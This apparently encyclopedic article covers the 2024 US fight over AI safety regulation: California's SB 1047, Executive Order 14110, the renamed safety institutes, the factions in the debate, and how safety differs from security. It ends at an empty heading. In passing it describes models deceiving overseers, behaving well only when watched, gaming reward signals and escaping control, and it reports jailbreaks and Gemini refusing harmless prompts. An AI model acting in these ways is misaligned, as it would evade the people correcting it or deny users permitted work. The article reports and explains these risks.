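# The 2024 United States debate over AI safety regulation: safety, security and the charge of state control

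## The people, laws and terms in the 2024 debate

In 2024 legislators, companies, researchers and investors in the United States disputed whether government should oversee the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. People who feared a catastrophe wanted binding duties on the companies that build such models. Their opponents answered that these duties would slow progress, shield large companies from competition and hand the state control over a general-purpose technology. The dispute reached Congress and the White House, but the hardest fighting was in California, over a bill called SB 1047. The main events were these:

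- May 30, 2023: the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI.
- October 30, 2023: President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which obliges developers of the largest models to report to the federal government.
- November 1, 2023: the Department of Commerce announces a US AI Safety Institute.
- February 2024: Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduces SB 1047.
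- September 29, 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes the bill.
- November 5, 2024: Donald Trump wins the presidential election.
- January 20, 2025: Trump revokes Biden's order on the first day of the new term.

### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to measure before a model exists, so lawmakers instead used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The usual legal threshold in 2024 was 10^26 operations. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, cited researchers' estimates that no model had yet reached that figure and that OpenAI's GPT-4 fell just short of it. A rule with this threshold therefore applied to the next generation of models, not to those already in use.

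Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes these numbers, so anyone can run or modify the model. The developer cannot recall it afterwards, and users can remove its safeguards.

In the 2024 debate over regulation, "existential risk" nearly always meant the risk of human extinction. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) notes that people who work on controlling advanced AI use the term this way, while AI ethics researchers also use it for threats to the existence of a particular person or community.

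### The extinction statement

The 2023 statement brought that meaning into general use. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI developers, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. No one from Meta's leadership signed. The statement had more than 350 signatories when it was released, according to Roose's *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023).

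The one-sentence 2023 statement on AI risk proposed no policy, so a signatory could want a new federal agency or no new law at all. The signatories later disagreed over the first serious bill, SB 1047. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had signed the statement, said in June 2024 that the bill's regulation was coming too early.

### Executive Order 14110

Five months after the statement, Biden signed an executive order that covered far more than extinction. Harris and Jaikaran counted more than 100 actions that it required of over 50 federal bodies, in eight policy areas that ranged from visas for AI specialists to civil rights and consumer protection. Section 4.2 mattered most for frontier models.

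*Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a model trained on broad data with at least tens of billions of parameters. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and escaping human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if it has safeguards against these uses.

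Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing such models or intended to. They had to tell the government about:

- their training activities, current and planned, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done in response.

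Until the Secretary set more exact conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the location and total computing power of each. The order applied this requirement to clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second within one data center. At that rate a cluster performs 10^26 operations in a little under twelve days, though real training runs use only part of the theoretical capacity. Under a separate provision, the Secretary had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

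Biden relied on the Defense Production Act to require the reports from developers. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) describes it as a Korean War-era law that lets the president speed up and expand the supply of goods for national defense. Using it meant Biden did not have to wait for Congress. It also drew objections on the right, where analysts at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, contrasted the law's defense purpose with the order's wider concern with discrimination and job losses.

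The order did not require companies to get a license. A company that had filed its reports could train and release a model without waiting for an answer, and section 4.2 gave officials no power to refuse. The order did ask officials to consider going further. The Department of Homeland Security had to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing" models that might help people build weapons of mass destruction, and the Department of Commerce had to consult the public on open-weight models, including on possible regulation. So a critic in 2024 could fairly call the order a first step, but it was wrong to call it a permit system.

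### The AI Safety Institute

Two days after the signing, the administration announced the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, which would do the technical work. The announcement came on November 1, during an international AI safety summit in Britain (Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). The institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency within the Department of Commerce that does not regulate companies. The Department of Commerce (2023) said the institute would evaluate the most advanced models, help develop standards for safety, security and testing, work out how to authenticate AI-generated content, and provide test environments for researchers.

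None of this let the institute block a model. It got access to unreleased systems through voluntary agreements, which only Anthropic and OpenAI had signed by the end of August 2024. The institute continued after the order ended, under a new name that omitted the word "safety".

### The repeal

In July 2024, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, defended the California bill because it would put safety testing into law, whereas a future administration could rescind an executive order, as Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*. The next administration rescinded the order six months later.

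The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked 78 orders and memoranda, including Biden's AI order. It describes the previous administration's practices in general as unpopular, inflationary and radical, but gives no reason specific to AI. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal the AI order, saying it held back innovation. Three days after the repeal, Trump signed another order (Federal Register, 2025) telling officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order.

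Federal interest in frontier models came back. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to let the government examine new models before release. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found some of the new order's tasks similar to those in an earlier order that Trump had revoked.

### Two camps and their names

Press accounts of 2024 usually described two sides. Safety advocates wanted government oversight of frontier models to prevent catastrophic harm. Hinton and Bengio backed SB 1047, as did Hendrycks's center and Encode Justice, a youth organization. Part of the advocates' money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to effective altruism. That movement tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and it has put much of its effort into extinction risks.

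Accelerationists wanted AI developed as fast as possible and opposed rules on building models. The name comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement whose name plays on effective altruism. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) describes the movement's creed as a moral imperative to accelerate technological change at all costs. The best-known well-funded opponents of SB 1047 were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and the startup incubator Y Combinator.

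Each side had unkind names for the other. Opponents called safety advocates "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists. Some people called themselves "accelerationists", but the word was also used as an accusation, and many people who opposed the bill had never described themselves that way. Wiener compared the debate to the rivalry between the Jets and the Sharks, the gangs in *West Side Story*.

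"Doomer" poorly describes many of the people it was aimed at. Hinton and Bengio helped invent the methods behind current AI. Mehlman and Perault observed in *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* (2024) that many people who want early regulation are also optimistic about the technology.

### Groups that fit neither camp

Researchers concerned with bias and present harms were already arguing with safety advocates before SB 1047 was introduced. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter received over 30,000 signatures. According to Bristow and colleagues, some researchers who study the social effects of AI objected that it focused on speculative risks and ignored harms the industry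 was already causing, such as discrimination and the mistreatment of workers. Some of these researchers regard talk of extinction as advertising, because it makes the product sound powerful.

Roytburg (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that over 80% of research collaborations stay within either safety or ethics. But *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), an analysis of 3,555 papers, identified several research problems that both fields share.

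The ethics researchers mostly agreed with the safety advocates that AI should be regulated. In *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, the AI Now Institute attacked the portrayal of AI rules as needless obstacles. Arnold and Toner (2024) argued in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* that the feud between the two groups mainly helped industry lobbyists. They proposed measures that both groups could support for their own reasons, including independent audits, a public system for tracking AI incidents and clear liability for harm.

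Academic defenders of open models opposed SB 1047 but not regulation in general. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, told Goldman that some proposals for AI rules were sensible but this one was not; he would have welcomed a law against non-consensual deepfake pornography. The Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li also opposed the bill, as did Yann LeCun, an academic who was then chief scientist of Meta, a company with a large stake in open-weight models. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, approved of the aim of making developers accountable. But he complained that the bill reflected a misunderstanding of who trains models, since public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers do so too.

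Libertarian policy analysts reached the same conclusion as the accelerationists for different reasons. Adam Thierer, one of the best known, argues for "permissionless innovation". Under this approach, as Winter and Bullock explain in *Radical Optionality*, government enforces existing laws and encourages voluntary standards. The argument rests on distrust of regulators and doesn't require believing that faster AI is a moral duty.

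China hawks judge AI policy by its effect on the American lead over China. Opponents of SB 1047 used the hawks' argument when they warned that the bill would let China get ahead. But hawks have no general objection to state power over technology. They tend to favor rules like the provision on foreign cloud customers in Biden's order. Arnold and Toner placed many of the "doomers" closer to Washington's national security hawks than to the left.

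### Why a two-sided picture misleads

People who described the debate as two-sided disagreed about who the sides were, which is one sign of a problem with that description. Bristow and colleagues were arguing against a supposed contest between ethics and safety, while Goldman described one between doomers and accelerationists. Safety advocates appear in both versions, but the first leaves out accelerationists and the second leaves out ethics advocates.

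Bristow and colleagues mainly argue that the underlying questions are separate. These include whether AI will soon be able to do most economically useful work, whether open models pose a significant risk, and whether the concentration of power in AI companies is undemocratic. People's answers may correlate, but many people hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype. Bristow and colleagues map these views by argument and do not measure how common the combinations are.

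Some survey evidence suggests that AI experts are not split into two hostile camps, at least in their beliefs about AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the views of 111 AI experts fell into two clusters, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Yet 78% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced systems will tend to pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation. The sample is small, and experts who share a belief about AI may still disagree about a bill. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, was puzzled by writers who expect AI disasters and agree that targeted rules are needed, but oppose the ones proposed.

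Mehlman and Perault proposed a different dividing line, between people who trust government to write good rules for AI and people who expect the rules to protect established companies. This division explains some odd alliances. For example, a UK Parliament report on language models cited both a16z and the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, on the danger that large firms would capture the regulator. But this division oversimplifies too, because the Open Markets Institute wants vigorous government action against monopolies and shares little with a16z beyond that fear. Perault, whose byline now lists him as head of AI policy at a16z, also has an interest in where the line is drawn.

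Opinion in Congress did not divide strictly by party. The Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican John Thune sponsored an AI accountability bill together. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Zoe Lofgren preferred strengthening existing agencies to creating a new one for AI.

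## How safety, security and social control differ

In 2024 Americans used "AI safety" as a label for several different worries, so two people could argue over a bill without having the same danger in mind. Most of these worries fall under three headings:

- A safety concern is a worry that an AI system will cause serious harm by accident, through misuse or by acting against its developers' intentions.
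- A security concern is a worry that an adversary will steal, attack, exploit or overtake a nation's AI systems.
- A social-control concern is a worry that whoever governs AI will use it to decide what people may say, learn or build.

Three questions help to tell them apart.

| Concern | Where does the threat come from? | Who needs protection? | What do people want the government to do? |
|---|---|---|---|
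| Safety | The AI system, or a person who misuses it | Anyone the system could harm | Make developers test their models and guard against harm |
| Security | Rival states, spies and criminal hackers | The nation and the owners of its AI systems | Protect models and chips, vet foreign customers, stay ahead of rivals |
| Social control | The government, or a company that controls a widely used model | People who use or build AI | Stay out, or limit anyone's power over speech and research |

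People concerned about safety or security usually want the government to do more. People concerned about social control worry about how officials or companies will use the added power, so in 2024 they often objected to safety rules. Someone can fear engineered pandemics, Chinese espionage and federal censorship all at once, and then has to decide which powers are worth the risk.

### Accident, misuse and loss of control

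Safety concerns fall into three types, based on how the harm happens. In an accident, the system fails and causes harm nobody intended, for example when a chatbot gives false medical advice and a patient follows it. In misuse, a person deliberately uses a working system to do harm. In loss of control, a system pursues goals its developers did not intend, and they cannot stop or correct it.

These dangers require different levels of AI capability. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) groups accidents and misuse together as one route to human extinction and treats AI systems with harmful goals as another. Misuse only requires a model good enough to help someone cause harm. The paper cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers used a drug-design system to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. Loss-of-control scenarios typically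 assume a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. So someone in 2024 who thought such systems were far off could dismiss the fear of losing control and still want rules against misuse.

Biden's executive order covered both misuse, such as help with weapons, and loss of control.

### How researchers separate safety from security

Other industries distinguished safety from security long before AI. In nuclear power, safety means preventing accidents and security means stopping people who want to cause harm, and governments negotiated over them separately. AI researchers have not agreed on where the boundary lies.

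*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two by whether the harm is intentional. It defines AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. AI security is the property of withstanding intentional attacks on the system's data, algorithms or operations, so that confidential information stays private and the system remains unaltered and available.

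They illustrate this with a message that Alice sends to Bob. The safety problem is noise on the line, which may corrupt the message. Alice therefore attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the text. Bob repeats the calculation, and if the results differ he knows something went wrong. The security problem is Eve, an eavesdropper who can rewrite the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To stop her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key, which only she and Bob have.

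In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) distinguish the two mainly by the direction of the harm. Safety protects the outside world from the system, and security protects the system from attackers. They apply this distinction to "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Critics had argued that jailbreaks did no harm because the bomb-making instructions they produced were naive and impractical. Qi and colleagues reply that the broken safeguard is a security failure even if no safety failure follows, and that people will be able to extract more dangerous information from later models.

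Testing for safety also differs from testing for security. A developer can estimate how often accidents happen from a large sample of ordinary use. But an attacker who finds a failure that occurs by chance once in a million uses may be able to trigger it every time, so security testers focus more on the worst case than on the average.

The main disagreement is over misuse. Suppose someone tricks a chatbot into writing malicious software. Lin and colleagues classify this as a security matter, because the attacker acted on purpose. Qi and colleagues call the broken safeguard a security failure and the damage to other people's computers a safety failure. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defines AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether "deliberate or accidental", and limits AI security to protecting AI systems themselves from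 attack. Under that definition, the malicious software is a safety matter. A government can therefore relabel its work on misuse from "safety" to "security" without changing the work.

These research definitions also leave out much of what politicians mean by security. Lin and colleagues are concerned with protecting an AI system, whereas a senator who talks about AI and national security may mean that China could build better systems. That could happen even if American systems were perfectly secure in the researchers' sense.

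The confusion had practical effects in 2024. Qi and colleagues report that members of a panel convened by the National AI Advisory Committee, a federal advisory body, argued over the scope of the US AI Safety Institute. Some worried about ever-wider definitions of AI safety, and others replied that the institute could not meet its safety objectives with a narrow one. Qi and colleagues also warn that academics may ask for "AI safety" rules and assume these cover attacks, while legislators used to the older distinction may write rules that leave attacks out.

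### Three refusals

The three questions are easiest to test on cases where a model says no.

Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. The refusal protects strangers from a person who wants to kill. At most, the government might require the developer to test that the refusal works. This is a safety concern about misuse. The restriction fits the harm closely, because very few people have a lawful use for the recipe and the refusal doesn't favor anyone's politics. A strict libertarian could still call it social control, because it limits what someone may learn.

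Whether a model should help improve the design of a military chip depends on who is asking. Helping an American engineer at a defense company would be fine, but helping a foreign spy would be a security concern. A model can rarely identify its users, so any effective rule has to apply to the company, which must check its customers, as Biden's order proposed for foreign users of American cloud computing. These checks may also create a social-control concern, because a company that verifies everyone's identity learns who asked what.

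When a model refuses to write a joke about a politician, the relevant concern is social control, since nobody's life is in danger and the politician needs little protection from jokes. If the model will joke about one party's politicians but not the other's, its developer has favored one party. How serious the concern is depends on who wanted the refusal. A company that chooses it is making an editorial decision, and users can switch to a competitor. If an official demanded it, users may have no alternative.

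The last case becomes harder if the user wants a fake recording of the politician confessing to a crime, for release on the eve of an election. The recording would harm the politician and deceive voters, and the British institute's founding paper listed large-scale disinformation among the misuse risks the institute planned to study. But someone has to decide what counts as disinformation, and a government has a conflict of interest when it decides this about its opponents.

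### Where the concerns overlap

Safety and security overlap most clearly in theft. If spies steal a model's weights, that is a security failure. They can then remove the safeguards and use the model to attack other people, which is a safety failure. Qi and colleagues conclude that security is often a precondition for safety. Lin and colleagues add that safety problems can also lead to security problems, since an attacker can exploit an accidental flaw. For example, a propagandist can use a model's predictable biases.

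Safety and security can also conflict. Lin and colleagues note that making a system more transparent helps developers find faults but may show attackers where it is weak.

Loss of control is hard to classify if intent is what separates safety from security. Lin and colleagues put misaligned goals under safety because no human attacker is involved. Yet a model that deceives its overseers is more like an adversary than a source of random error. If it behaves well only while people are watching, a sample of its ordinary behavior is poor evidence of what it will do unobserved, so testers need the worst-case methods used in security.

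Social control overlaps with safety wherever testers must judge speech. Testing whether a model is biased, manipulative or misleading requires a view of what is fair or true, and people with different politics will disagree about that. The same problem arises in security when officials look for foreign propaganda in a Chinese model's answers. The suspicion that "safety" can extend to control over opinion therefore has a real basis in these kinds of testing. It has very little basis in others, such as testing whether a model can help someone culture a pathogen, which requires knowledge of biology.

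### "Trust and safety"

Another source of confusion predates the 2024 debate. Social media companies called their content moderation teams "trust and safety". These teams removed posts or banned users for things like harassment, hate speech and false claims, and American conservatives had complained for years that the teams were biased against them. When AI companies restricted what their chatbots would say and also called this "safety", many critics assumed it was the same activity.

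In a long essay of June 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, compared the argument over limits on AI to the earlier one over social media, in which he said governments and activists had imposed their views on the platforms (Gordon, 2023, *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen*). He accepted that any platform must restrict some speech, such as incitement to violence, but predicted that each restriction would lead to demands for more. Gordon noted that the essay gave no specific example of AI censorship going too far.

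AI companies' own vocabulary made it easy to confuse work on catastrophic risks with content moderation. OpenAI used "safety" both for that work and for the safeguards that stopped ChatGPT from answering hateful, violent or adult prompts. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) reports word counts from 424 articles on OpenAI's website. "Safe" and related words appeared 64 times in 2022 and 687 times in 2024, while "ethics" and its variants appeared only seven times in 2024. Of the 52 research articles that OpenAI tagged "Ethics & Safety", only seven used any form of the word "ethics" in the text. Readers of the website in 2024 therefore saw "safety" often and rarely saw another word that might have distinguished offensive content from catastrophe, although the counts can't show what a writer meant by "safety" in each case.

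### The Gemini image incident

At the start of February 2024, Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot that let users request pictures of people. Within three weeks, users were sharing historically inaccurate results. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported that Gemini inserted people of various ethnicities into historical scenes and often played down or left out white people. The best-known case was a black George Washington. Users also complained that Gemini refused requests for pictures of white people. On February 22, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

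The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible for Google Search, apologized in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid the failures of earlier image generators, including violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people. Google had also tuned it to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity.

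According to Raghavan, this went wrong in two ways. The tuning for variety did not account for requests where variety was plainly wrong, such as those for a specific historical setting. The model also became much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts that it treated as sensitive. Raghavan denied that Google wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any group, and Gizmodo (2024) described his denial as firm. He promised extensive testing before the feature returned and warned that Gemini would make other mistakes.

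Critics thought the bias was deliberate. In December 2024 Andreessen told the journalist Bari Weiss that AI had been a "censorship machine" from the beginning and that this was "100% intentional", citing the black George Washington as an example. According to UnHerd (2024), he reasoned that large groups of employees at AI companies write policies and build them into the models, so what users see is mostly deliberate. He added that most of these employees shared the same progressive politics, and that political control of AI would be far more dangerous than political control of social media because AI will become "the control layer for everything".

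Part of this is correct, and Google admitted it. Employees did decide that Gemini should show a range of people, and users had no say. That doesn't mean anyone wanted a black George Washington. A rule that makes sense for football players gives absurd results for the first president, and Google had to apologize publicly and withdraw a new product. Still, this explanation comes from Google, which had an obvious interest in calling the result an error.

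The incident is weaker evidence about the regulation that Congress and California were considering. The tuning that Raghavan described concerned diversity and offensive images, which are traditional trust and safety issues, rather than weapons or loss of control, and by Google's account no government had asked for it. The incident does support a concern about social control by companies, since a few employees changed what every user saw and users had to discover this for themselves. Under the definition that Lin and colleagues propose, Gemini also had an accidental safety failure, because it produced offensive results that nobody intended, even though the incident is treated as a case of too much safety.

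### Britain replaces "Safety" with "Security"

In 2025 both Britain and the United States removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. The first change came in Britain, where Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced on February 14 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute.

In a letter to the chair of Parliament's science committee, Kyle (2025) cited the risks of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as reasons for the change. The institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which Kyle's department would handle elsewhere. It would get a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Kyle also kept loss of control within the institute's remit, citing the 2025 International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from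 the models themselves".

Kyle's written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), says the new name better reflects priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is not quite right, because the founding paper of 2023 listed societal impacts, including biased outputs, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy, as one of four areas for early evaluations. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported objections from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI.

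The AI Security Institute kept the other three areas. Its research topics include cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment (whether systems behave as intended), control and autonomy, and it still tests leading models before their release. It also kept some of the societal work, studying how AI systems might influence people's views. In July 2026 the government abolished Kyle's old department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The British institute's remit narrowed along with its change of name, losing most of the work that critics could have described as policing opinion.

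### The American institute changes its name twice

The American change was more openly political. A former senior Department of Commerce official told Axios (2025) in February that being "allergic" to the word "safety" might have no short-term effect, but warned of losing visibility into the most powerful models. Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that by April, Trump's instruction to remove "ideological bias" from AI had reached scientists at NIST (the institute's parent agency) and their outside partners.

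On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The statement gives no example of censorship, and the institute never had the power to block a model.

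Lutnick's wording also mixes the concerns. He accused officials of using security as cover for social control, then gave the center tasks that were mostly about national security. Carvao (2025) called the language "somewhat contradictory" because Lutnick wanted companies to meet national security standards but not be limited by them.

CAISI's list of tasks shows what changed better than its name does. CAISI kept the voluntary agreements with developers and continued to test models, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. Its new duties included assessing foreign AI systems, looking for hidden backdoors and foreign influence in them, and opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The list omits loss of control, which Kyle had explicitly kept in Britain, and the authentication of AI-generated content, one of the institute's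 original tasks.

Observers disagreed over whether the change created a new institution. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement MacKenzie published for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described it as the same core mission under a new name. A month after the announcement, Carvao saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and international competition.

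Events have supported both readings. Testing expanded, and in May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently supplied versions with reduced safeguards so that testers could see what the models could do. The fear that the government would lose sight of the most powerful models had not come true by then. But NIST described the purpose of the testing in terms of national security and international competition, and CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements to match Lutnick's instructions.

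CAISI got its second new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. A change in who supervises the center may matter more than the name. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House.

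### One test, three purposes

Whatever an institute calls itself, its main tool is the pre-release test, in which examiners give a model questions and tasks. They can check whether it will explain how to make a nerve agent, which is a safety concern. They can look for ways a spy could steal its weights, which is a security concern. They can also ask it about politicians and score the answers for political slant, which gives officials a way to exercise social control. The same staff can do all three under the same agreement with the developer.

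The federal government already considers political slant when it buys AI. In July 2025 Trump signed an order that bars agencies from contracting with companies whose chatbots display partisan bias. The order lists diversity programs and critical race theory as examples of such bias (Michigan Public, 2025). Trump's AI plan also directed NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. An analysis from Brookings, a Washington research institute, likened the policy to top-down censorship. The order covers only federal contracts, so companies whose chatbots are judged biased can still sell them to other customers.

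A power to refuse release would be more serious. When the administration began to consider a formal review of new models in May 2026, critics feared that it would deny release to models it considered "woke", or extract other favors from companies. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* thought that some worry was justified but still welcomed the administration's new interest in safety. (The columnist disclosed a fiancé who works at Anthropic.)

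Outsiders need to see a test's questions to judge which concern it serves. Britain's institute publishes many of its testing tools. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By November the American center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Nothing in these reports shows that the center tests unreleased models for political slant, but the secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check.

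## The safety advocates' case for government oversight

Safety advocates argued for oversight in journal papers, open letters and newspaper columns, often in support of California's SB 1047. Put in order, their case has five premises:

1. Frontier models may soon be able to cause mass harm, or help someone cause it.
2. Developers would not bear the full cost of that harm, and competition pushes them to cut corners.
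3. Voluntary promises do not hold under that pressure.
4. Rules made before a disaster can lower the risk at an acceptable cost.
5. Government can do this competently.

A person who accepts that AI is dangerous can still oppose oversight, for example because they expect officials to handle it badly or companies to take the same precautions anyway.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) presents the fullest version of the case. *Science* published the short paper, by 25 researchers, in its final form in May 2024. The Center for AI Safety and Encode Justice made the case politically. The center's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*.

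### The danger as advocates saw it in 2024

In the *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues wrote that investment in training the leading models was tripling each year, while chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient each year. If those rates multiply, the effective computing power behind the leading models was growing about tenfold a year. The researchers thought governments should take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform people in many critical domains within this decade or the next, though they did not claim to know when it would match people.

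Safety advocates expected mass harm to come from misuse or from loss of control. They thought loss of control could start with ordinary flaws in training. Developers train a model with a reward signal that only approximates what they want, and the model may learn to satisfy the signal without doing what they meant. Training data also never covers every situation, so a model that behaves well in training may behave badly in a new one. If it is also good at hacking, persuasion and planning, people may be unable to stop it. Bengio and colleagues pointed out that computer worms have long been able to spread and avoid detection.

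Other advocates thought the danger was close. In August 2024, Bengio and Hinton wrote to California's leaders with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard. Their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) described a real possibility that some catastrophic risks would emerge "within years, rather than decades". Kohler and Klaus (2024) reported in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that Anthropic expected a potential for serious misuse in perhaps one to three years.

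Critics objected that none of this had happened, and some investors called it science fiction. The four professors admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but judged them probable enough to justify testing. They also argued that if the risks were fictional, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This second argument is weaker, because a company can think a risk is imaginary and still object to paying for tests and lawyers.

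### Casado's demand for evidence

Martin Casado, a partner at a16z and one of the most forceful opponents of SB 1047, made a more careful objection in *a16z partner Martin Casado* (2024). He argued that regulators should concentrate on "marginal risk", a new class of risk that a new technology brings and existing policy cannot handle. The baseline is what people can already do with existing computer systems. If a search engine would give a poisoner the same instructions as a chatbot, the chatbot adds no marginal risk. Casado's example of a real marginal risk was the early internet worm.

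Casado thought that by this standard the case against AI still consisted of research questions and hypotheticals. Earlier warnings had also been wrong. Many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security. People had also predicted that deepfakes would skew the 2024 presidential election, but Casado knew of no meaningful example.

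Casado conceded in an interview that venture capitalists are biased and should not lead the debate, as Brice (2024) reported in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*. But people without a financial stake also wanted evidence before regulation, and some of them took the danger seriously. Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist, co-wrote both the *Science* paper and a proposal for evidence-based AI policy. Song thought many of the AI bills then pending in American legislatures were rushed.

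Safety advocates replied that the warning about GPT-2 had been wrong, which was some reason to discount the next one, but that GPT-2's harmlessness revealed little about what a much more capable model could do. Tests don't settle the matter either because, as Bengio and colleagues noted, they can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one.

The companies also hold much of the evidence. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, wrote in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024) that the companies have substantial non-public information about what their systems can do and only weak obligations to share it with governments. So anyone who wants evidence before regulation has a reason to support compulsory testing and disclosure. Song's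 proposal included more transparency, and the two sides were closer on this point than they sounded.

Bengio and colleagues also suggested rules that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities and relax if progress slowed. This answers much of Casado's objection, because strict rules would apply only once the evidence existed. The proposal depends on tests that can detect when a model has reached those capabilities.

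### What later evidence added

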